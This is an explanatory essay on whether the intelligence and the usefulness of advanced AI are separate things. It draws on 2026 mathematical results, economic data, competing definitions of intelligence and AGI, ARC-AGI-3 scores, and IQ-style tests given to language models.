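# Intelligence and usefulness as separate measures of advanced AI

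## Why the question arises and what "separate" can mean

People judge progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by two standards, intelligence and usefulness. A system becomes more intelligent when it reasons better or answers harder questions, and more useful when it does more of the work that people want done. Some writers add a third standard, the approach of a "singularity", a break in history that runaway technical progress would cause. In 2026, the natural expectation that a more intelligent machine would be more useful came into doubt.

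On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers thin out and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the proof is around 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Alpöge says that he steered the search himself and that Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

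That September, OpenAI also presented a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and said an internal model had produced it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covered both the result and the dispute over its origins. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. In *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) called it probably the biggest day of scientific advancement in history and noted that the next day's front page of the New York Times did not mention it. By December, djbinder (2026) was describing the leading systems in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* as "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems".

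Daily life shows much less of this. The economist Noah Smith observes on his blog Noahpinion that most people now use AI every day but still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck much as before. He finds employment largely undisturbed and productivity growth decent but unremarkable. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, sees no AI boom in the productivity data, and neither does the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). All three were writing before the Riemann proof, and a theorem about primes would not be expected to change national output within two weeks anyway. The puzzle is that most people already have access to systems of this general kind, yet the effect on output is still hard to find.

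People were already discussing the mismatch in November 2025, before the proofs. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, that the models "seem smarter than their economic impact would imply". Sutskever agreed, and found it hard to reconcile the models' results on hard tests with an economic impact that seemed "dramatically behind". As an example, he described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points that out, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

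Sutskever offered two tentative explanations, both involving reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt is used to adjust its later behaviour. This stage may leave models too narrowly focused to do basic things. Or companies may choose the practice tasks partly with the published tests in mind, so that scores rise faster than general ability. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel said the second would have the better career. Sutskever thought the models were like the first student, but even more so.

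If he is right, the models are less intelligent than they look, and the gap to explain is between test scores and ability. The results of 2026 count somewhat against this reading, at least in mathematics, because nobody can train a model on the answer to a problem that no one has solved. They do not refute it, since a student with 10,000 hours of mathematics behind them might settle an open question and still be little help in an ordinary office. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, looks for the cause outside the models, in governance and other frictions. Sutskever himself expects the models to have a strong impact eventually. In an earlier interview, Patel asked him to imagine that language models had created little economic value by 2030. He thought this unlikely, but his best explanation for it was poor reliability.

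### Basic terms

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its core is a neural network, a long series of mathematical operations governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. In training, the network receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word more probable. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", where the network should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. Further training, much of it on people's judgements of which answer is best, turns the predictor into a chatbot or a system that can write code or work through maths problems.

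An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. In a typical agent, a language model chooses a step, such as opening a file or sending an email, receives the result, and then chooses the next step until the job is finished or abandoned. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. The same model may do well in one harness and badly in another, so a result on a long task reflects both the model and the harness.

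A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with people. One popular benchmark, GSM8K, contains more than eight thousand primary-school arithmetic word problems. Another, FrontierMath, includes problems up to the level of research mathematics. A good score can overstate a system's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on newer ones, which suggests that many of the older problems were in its training data.

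Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on which people and which tasks, so the term easily causes confusion in arguments. Smith writes that AGI "is certainly here", but someone with a stricter definition could deny this while agreeing with him about what existing systems can do.

### From capability to social usefulness

Several steps lie between building an intelligent machine and making the public better off, as the example of diagnosing a skin rash shows. Suppose a model can name a rash from a photograph. This is a capability, meaning something a system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The evidence would normally be the model's score on a benchmark of photographs with known diagnoses, but such scores can mislead. The Yale Review's essay describes a neural network, reported in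 a 2018 paper, that sorted skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy. It turned out to be relying partly on rulers, which often appeared in photographs of the malignant lesions and not in the others. A clinic that photographed its patients without a ruler would have found the network less accurate than its test results suggested.

Task usefulness is the degree to which a person who needs a real piece of work done would accept the system's output. A doctor, for example, may have a blurred photograph and a patient who forgets to mention a new medicine, and needs to know what to rule out and what to prescribe as well as the diagnosis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called ChatGPT "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". The Yale Review objects that such comparisons rest on benchmarks, without extended assessment in real settings. Altman could still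 be right, but the objection shows that evidence of a capability is being used in place of evidence from clinics.

The tool adds to economic output only if the clinic also uses it. The clinic may not do so if the insurer refuses to pay or if the doctor would be held responsible for the tool's mistakes. Even a clinic that adopts it treats more people only if the time saved goes to other patients. If the main delay is the wait for a biopsy, patients who get a first opinion sooner will just wait longer for the biopsy.

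Social usefulness is the net benefit to people in general from using a system, after accounting for harms. Here the measure is whether patients recover sooner. Many rashes clear up regardless of the diagnosis, so some correct diagnoses change nothing. Other patients get the right cream a month earlier, and a few are falsely reassured about a cancer.

To see how the steps combine, suppose 1,000 patients have a rash. The doctors alone diagnose 85% correctly, and the tool diagnoses 95% correctly. The clinic uses the tool for 200 of the patients and always follows it, and a correct diagnosis leads to better treatment half the time. The tool then yields 20 more correct diagnoses and helps 10 people.

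| Change to the example | Extra correct diagnoses | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| None: 95% accuracy, 200 patients | 20 | 10 |
| Raise accuracy to 99% | 28 | 14 |
| Extend use to all 1,000 patients | 100 | 50 |
| Lower accuracy to 85%, extend use to all | 0 | 0 |

In this clinic, wider use would do far more good than a better model. But a tool no better than the doctors helps nobody, however widely the clinic uses it. The benefit depends on capability multiplied by the other quantities, so capability matters but does not by itself determine how large the benefit will be. The figures leave out harms and costs, which could make the total negative.

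### Three senses of "separate"

Saying that intelligence and usefulness are separate may mean that they are different concepts, that tests can measure them separately, or that neither causes the other. Much of the disagreement arises because people switch between these claims.

Two properties are distinct if a thing could have one without the other. An empty room at 21 °C has a temperature, but nobody is there to be comfortable. Likewise, a model that its makers keep on a server and never run still has its capabilities but is of no use to anyone. The distinction also arises in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the machine's work gives no such insight. Their definition of proof is radical, and the hypothesis is proved whether or not one accepts it. But their objection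 has merit, since a mathematician may want to know why a theorem holds, and 17 million lines of correct code may not explain that.

Even if intelligence and usefulness are different concepts, measuring them separately requires a score for each that does not depend on the other, and cases in which the scores disagree. For example, a tape measure gives a player's height, and games roughly indicate basketball skill. Height predicts skill fairly well across the whole population, but much less well among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall. How well one measurement can stand in for another therefore depends on the group being compared. Similarly, a benchmark may predict usefulness well when comparing an AI model from 2020 with one from 2026, but badly when comparing two rivals released in the same week.

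Causal independence, the strongest of the three claims, means that changing one thing would leave the other unchanged. Temperature and comfort are not causally independent, because heating a cold room makes the people in it more comfortable. They are still separate things, and the effect of temperature on comfort varies. Warming a room from 12 °C to 20 °C is welcome, but warming it from 28 °C to 36 °C is not, and humidity and clothing also matter. Height similarly helps a basketball player, but tall players still have to learn to dribble.

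A correlation between intelligence and usefulness also doesn't show that one causes the other. A company with more money can pay for both more training and more careful product design, so its models' scores and its customers' satisfaction might rise together even if neither affected the other. To test whether a model's intelligence affects its usefulness, one would have to change the model while keeping the product, users and task the same.

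### Two simple answers

One common response is to define intelligence as whatever gets useful things done. On this view, a system that proves theorems but changes nothing else is less intelligent than its scores suggest. Sutskever's bug-swapping model is an example. This definition ties a vague word to something people can observe, and cramming for tests earns no credit under it. Oddly, though, it also implies that a model becomes less intelligent when people use it less, such as when a clinic cancels its subscription. A defender can reply that intelligence depends on the useful work a system would do if given the chance. That repair is sensible, but it brings the definition much closer to capability.

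The opposite response is that intelligence and usefulness are separate things. Smith comes close to this view when he treats intelligence as "just one production factor among many". He thinks AI could transform productivity without being much smarter than an individual person, because companies can run many copies of it at once and because it handles quantities of data that no person could. Separating the two would explain how machines can prove theorems while the economy barely changes. But if any amount of intelligence were compatible with any amount of usefulness, results at work could never count as evidence about intelligence, and yet people judge doctors and plumbers by their results all the time. Smith's wording doesn't imply this stronger claim, since adding more of one production factor normally raises output by an amount that depends on the other factors.

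## Definitions of machine intelligence, and which of them already include usefulness

Whether a machine could be intelligent without being useful depends on the definition of intelligence. Some definitions concern how well a system reaches goals or learns, while others concern how much valuable work it can do, so the same system can meet one definition and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definitions. With evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those that require efficient learning, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions because there was too little evidence about how much labour AI had replaced. AI has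 improved a great deal since then, so some of these results may have changed, but newer evidence would not remove the disagreement between the definitions.

### Achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed definitions that psychologists had proposed, then defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, whether a program, a dog or a person. The environment sends it observations and a reward, a number showing how well it is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

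To turn this into a single score, they add up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ is the intelligence of the agent π, which is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has about one in a million.

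The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

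Under this formula, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It does extremely well in one environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition, from which others might develop a test.

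A deeper problem is that K depends on the computer that runs the programs, called the reference machine. Changing the machine alters the length of any shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits, but the length is in an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about 1,000. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) imagined an environment in which the first move decides everything, with one action leading to full reward forever and another to none. They chose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total. An agent that happens to open with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and one that opens with the other scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. They also proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, a reference machine can be chosen that brings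 its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected little effect among simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of what makes a machine natural. One could require that the machine be easy to describe on some other machine, but then somebody has to choose that other machine, so the formula does not quite avoid human judgements about which problems matter, as it was meant to.

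### The objection from power

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, once gave a definition much like Legg and Hutter's in conversation. The other person asked whether that would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He could have defined it as skill with abstract concepts instead, but the most powerful people are not the most skilled at that. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. In Patel's view, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together.

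This is a good objection to the short verbal definition, but most of it does not apply to the formula, because all agents face the same environments. A president's army and budget belong to the environment μ, and only the president's way of choosing actions belongs to π. A fair comparison would put someone else in the same office and see who achieved more. Similarly, chess ratings are informative because both players start with the same pieces.

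The formula also counts expected success, which can differ from what actually happens. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the 13th round, an intelligent player has noticed the pattern and says yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice, given what the player knew. A dictator's career could similarly owe a great deal to luck.

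Another reply is that power also requires other traits, such as charm, ambition and a willingness to take risks. Ten more IQ points would probably help most politicians, and a person with an IQ of 70 is unlikely to become president. So intelligence may contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful person is not the most intelligent. But this reply is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's definition, which measures intelligence only by results. If charm wins rewards in environments that contain people, then charm is part of intelligence as they define it. Their definition gives these environments little weight because they are complex, but that hardly explains why charm should be separate from intelligence.

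Holding resources constant also requires deciding what counts as part of the agent and what counts as its surroundings. It is unclear where a politician's reputation or an AI model's harness belongs. Changing the harness raised one model's score on a recent test of learning from 62.7% to 99.9%.

### Learning new skills efficiently

That test grew out of a different definition, which the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can produce high skill in a system that cannot cope with anything new. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to master a new task. The measurement must allow for the system's starting knowledge and for how much the new task differs from the old ones. If two systems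 start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet would judge the student who practised for 100 hours to be the more intelligent of Sutskever's two programming students.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether Chollet's definition covers everything people mean by "intelligence", though it grants that efficient learning is one sign of it. Legg and Hutter had earlier considered a young child, who learns fast but makes mistakes any adult would avoid. On Chollet's definition, the child might well be more intelligent than its parents. Some people will find that insightful, while others will see it as a reason to look for another definition.

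Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests based on this idea. Its latest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the aim. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas about things like objects, shapes and gravity. They also required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries.

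Players earn points by finishing levels in few actions. For each level, the scorers divide a human baseline by the number of actions the AI took and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so calculating for longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

To set the human baseline, the foundation paid about 500 members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Around ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that every person could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players solved the easiest of the 25 public games, but only 2 of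 14 solved the hardest. Across all the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, so the typical person fails more often than not. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder still.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, before the end of the year, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, it scored 96.7% with this harness, so limited memory probably explains much of its lower score with the standard one. The second harness also seems to allow a fairer comparison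 with people, who do not lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness.

With the second harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it describes a better-than-typical player. Before the launch, the foundation expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games.

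The foundation nevertheless does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this. Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite endings. The caution is reasonable, although the foundation designs each test around whatever AI still does badly, so it will probably always have another test to set. Chollet's own definition gives another reason for caution, because an action count leaves out any practice a model had on similar games during training. The foundation believes that such practice made its two earlier tests less useful, and it made the private games unlike the public ones to limit the problem.

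A high score on these games is evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, but it has no direct use because nobody needs the games solved. Conversely, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, better harnesses are economically valuable because they allow more tasks to be automated, even if they do not bring AGI closer. In the foundation's trials, a special harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

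### Doing economically valuable work

OpenAI included usefulness in its definition of AGI from the start. Its 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of valuing tasks by what people will pay for rather than by the taste of AI researchers. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means. A system might outperform people in most occupations without doing so for most hours worked or most wages paid. Care for a relative at home is valuable too, but it might not count at all.

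*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats the choice of economic value as a value judgement that someone with other values could reasonably reject. Researchers at Google DeepMind rejected that choice when they proposed their own scale of AGI levels. They wanted the test tasks to include things that people value for reasons other than money, even where these are harder to measure.

Some economic standards also consider outcomes. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) discusses a requirement that ChatGPT generate $100 billion in profits before anyone can declare AGI. Profits depend on much besides the machine. If a competitor halved its prices, the same model would earn less and, by this standard, be further from AGI. "Transformative AI" is a related term for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is sensible for preparing for large changes, but it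 describes effects on the world and gives little information about how the machine thinks. OpenAI now puts less emphasis on AGI than it did in the Charter, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which covers the principles Altman published that April.

### One formula with different weights

Legg and Hutter's score is a weighted sum of results on many tasks, and a usefulness score can have the same form. Suppose an AI and a person each try three kinds of task, with invented results between 0 and 1.

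| | Answering questions | Office work | Physical work | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.31 |
| Person | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Someone who thinks of intelligence mainly as answering questions might choose the first set of weights. The AI's total is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.715, which beats the person's. An employer who mostly needs office and physical work done might choose the second set, and the same person easily beats the same AI. If office and physical work get equal weight, the AI wins only when answering questions gets more than about 57% of the weight.

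Equal weights would favour the person, by 0.67 to 0.42, but equal weighting is also a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes this point about an AGI test that gives ten mental abilities 10% each. A system that scored 90% on speed would gain 9 points, even if it could not store new memories. Reynolds would give speed a weight of 6%, which cuts the gain to 5.4 points, because a system can still learn without speed but cannot build on what it has done without memory. Other tests modelled on human psychology, such as the framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also need weights to produce a single score.

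The weights also affect how progress looks. Raising the AI's score on questions from 0.95 to a perfect 1 adds 0.035 to its total under the first set of weights but only 0.01 under the second. Raising its score on office work from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.04 under the first set and 0.08 under the second. A company that concentrates on hard questions could therefore report steady gains in intelligence while its customers notice very little.

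The weights determine whether the AI or the person scores higher only because the AI is better at some kinds of task and worse at others. If it beat the person at all three kinds, it would score higher under any weights. Measured this way, intelligence and usefulness differ most for systems that are brilliant at some things and poor at others. A system that was better than people at everything would score higher than them on both measures, though by different amounts.

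### Whether value belongs in the definition

Suppose a company builds a system that can match any professional at any task but costs $5,000 an hour to run. Hardly anyone would use it. If intelligence meant economic value, cheaper electricity would make this system more intelligent. Aguilera Briones objects to the economic definition on similar grounds, arguing that economic value is not a cognitive property and that the definition mixes what a system can do with the economics of deploying it.

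Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition of intelligence. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They consider intelligence per unit of computation important, but treat it as a different quantity. Others include resources in the definition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

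Astra's results are a good argument for reporting the two quantities separately. Astra needed fewer moves than people, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts both doing something new and doing the same thing with fewer resources as progress in capability. It treats the measurement of social progress as beyond its scope.

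There is also a case for including value in the definition of intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that no intelligence is general, including the human kind. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest chess player in history, yet a modern computer program can easily beat him. On this view, people think of themselves as general because they rarely notice the tasks they cannot do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

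An AI also has limited resources, and if it spreads them over infinitely many tasks, it will have almost none for each. Somebody must therefore choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues would choose them by importance. Their proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that are beyond human ability. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Their definition is close to Chollet's, except that they reject human performance as the standard and exclude useless tasks.

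The argument from limited resources is persuasive as advice to engineers but weaker as an objection to Legg and Hutter. Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had answered in 2007 that such theorems assume all environments count equally, but their formula gives them different weights. The larger problem is that Goldfeder and colleagues never define utility. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possibilities, and call the choice largely irrelevant to their argument. But in the example of the AI and the person, changing what counted as important reversed the result, so two people could accept Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the goal and still disagree about which system was closer to it.

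### Which definitions allow separation

A definition of machine intelligence can include usefulness either as the ability to do valuable work or as value that people actually receive. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter concerns ability, so a system must be able to do useful work if people let it, but it would still count as AGI if nobody ever ran it. Only definitions based on outcomes, such as profit or a transformed society, require the system to have actually been useful.

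| Definition | Could a system be intelligent but not useful? |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in many environments | Yes, if it is too costly or nobody runs it, although a high score implies many potential uses |
| Chollet: learning new skills efficiently | Yes, if it has not yet learned anything that people need |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: learning important tasks quickly | Only if it has not yet learned those tasks, or nobody uses it |
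| OpenAI: outperforming people at most valuable work | Only if nobody uses it |
| Profit or social transformation | No |

Nearly all of these definitions also allow a machine to be useful without being intelligent. A spreadsheet program saves its users many hours, but it learns nothing and does only one kind of job. The exception is again a definition by outcome. If profit alone were the standard, a simple program that earned its owner $100 billion would qualify as AGI.

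## Whether answering most questions well makes an AI smarter than the average person

Many people who call an AI model smart have no formal definition in mind. They have asked it about tax law, a strange cough and the French Revolution, and its answers were better than most of their friends could have given. Set out in steps, their reasoning goes like this:

1. The AI answers more questions correctly than the average person.
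2. In people, answering more questions correctly indicates greater intelligence.
3. Whatever indicates intelligence in people also indicates it in machines.
4. Therefore, the AI is smarter than the average person.

The claim that an AI is smarter than the average person if it answers most questions well is easy to attack as it stands, because a single quiz proves little about anyone. A careful defender would require many questions, on many subjects, that were not in the AI's training data. The defender would also treat a high score as evidence that can mislead, just as a fever suggests infection but can have other causes, and would then conclude that the AI is probably smarter.

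In this form the argument is quite strong. People don't observe each other's intelligence directly, so they judge it by what others say and do. It seems unfair to judge a machine differently without a good reason.

### Which person and which questions

"The average person" may mean the median individual, who scores higher than half the population, or the average score, which perhaps nobody has. If nine out of ten people get 10% on a test and the other gets 100%, the average score is 19%. An AI that gets 15% beats nine of the ten people but still scores below the average.

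Some researchers set a higher standard. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a "well-educated adult", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. People who agree about what an AI can do could still disagree about whether it is smarter than the average person if they compare it with different groups.

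The choice of questions matters even more. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions written by specialists around the world. On the results page *Humanity's Last Exam*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 ranks first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and newer models may do better. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the new index, which Claude Opus 5.5 led at its launch with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

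An ordinary adult would presumably get few of the exam's questions right, apart from lucky guesses, but that is poor evidence that the adult is less intelligent than an AI that answers most of them. Suppose 100 specialists, each from a different field, took an exam with ten questions from each of their fields. If each specialist answered all ten questions in their own field correctly and none of the others, everyone would score 1%. An AI that got 55% in every field would outscore them all, yet in each field a specialist would beat it. The AI's greater total knowledge is impressive, but the specialists would score low mainly because they had not studied the other 99 fields.

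Questions that need no special education make for a fairer comparison. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents 544 such questions written by researchers at Google DeepMind. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

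The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeat, the average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score by this stricter rule, at 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

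These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got it wrong in four tries. Even so, the exam makes it doubtful that the best models do better than the average person on every kind of question. They clearly do better on written academic questions, but the average person may well be more dependable at counting mugs.

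### Why test scores are informative about people

Psychologists use IQ tests because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between people's scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the correlation is 0.5 and scores follow the usual bell curves, a good guess is that someone with a larger vocabulary than about 98% of people does better than about 84% of people at a spatial puzzle. The guess will often be wrong, but it is still useful.

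Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores on different tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews evidence that the factor also predicts job performance, education and health. Different sets of tests give nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95.

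Its cause is much less certain. Some psychologists have proposed a single underlying capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use, or that abilities help one another develop. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the well-established statistical pattern from the theory that a single capacity produces it. An employer can use the pattern to predict how well an applicant will learn a job without relying on the theory. Applying the test to a machine is riskier, because whatever links these abilities in people may be absent from the machine.

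A vocabulary test, for example, measures knowledge, but it is also indirect evidence of how well a person learns. People of the same age in the same country hear similar amounts of language, so those who can work out a word's meaning from few examples end up knowing more words. This inference fails for a dictionary, which contains words without having learned them. A language model did learn its words from examples, but it trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The size of its vocabulary is therefore little evidence of how efficiently it learns, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

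A person who can answer many questions about history, law and medicine has probably learned quickly and remembered well, but a model may have needed thousands of times as much reading to answer the same questions.

### Intelligence tests given to machines

Researchers have given AI models the tests that psychologists use on people. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) argues that models need to be compared directly with human ability and that such tests can track their progress. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, analysed results from the Mensa Norway test, which is available online, and from tests kept offline. Earlier systems had scored well below the human average, but by 2025 leading models matched and sometimes beat highly capable people. The offline tests are better evidence because a model is less likely to have seen their questions in training.

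An IQ of 130 means that someone scored higher than about 98% of the people in the sample used to set the test's scale. A model with the same score also did better on the test than about 98% of those people, but the score does not support the same predictions about its other abilities. A person with an IQ of 130 can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph, but we can't infer from the score that the model can. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that solving IQ-test puzzles is at best a sign of broader ability in one species, humans.

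An experiment with three classic tests gives a more detailed picture. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted them for both people and AI models:

- In Raven's matrices, the player sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out what belongs there.
- In a test of working memory, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one.
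- In a card-sorting test, the player matches cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and has to notice when the rule changes.

In the working-memory test, people scored 0.90 out of 1 on average. They scored 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so most of their errors came from forgetting. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added text to the picture, although the text contained no new information. They conclude that people have trouble remembering information while models have trouble working with it. GPT-5's improvement suggests that much of its trouble was in reading the picture.

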